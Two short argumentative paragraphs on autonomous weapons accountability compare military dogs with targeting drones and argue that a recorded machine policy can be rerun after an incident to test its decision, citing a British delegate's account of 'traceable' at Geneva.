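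Dogs are a better comparison than soldiers in the argument for tolerating unforeseen tactics, because they share few human limits and no court can try them. Commanders accept dogs because a dog works near its handler, has one short-range weapon and cannot plan a fire. In Schuller's terms, a dog has wide authority over how it moves but very small capabilities. The comparison is fair for a small drone with a net, but it does not support the same tolerance for a planner that can choose where to drop bombs in a city.

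After an incident, investigators who have the machine's policy and a record of its inputs can rerun the decision thousands of times, with the hospital moved a mile away, and see whether the policy still chooses the same strike. They can't do this with a soldier, whose account of why they acted may be mistaken or dishonest, or with a dog, which can't give an account. The British delegate in Geneva described "traceable" similarly, as the ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an output. Investigators lose this advantage if the drone keeps no record or the record is lost in the crash.
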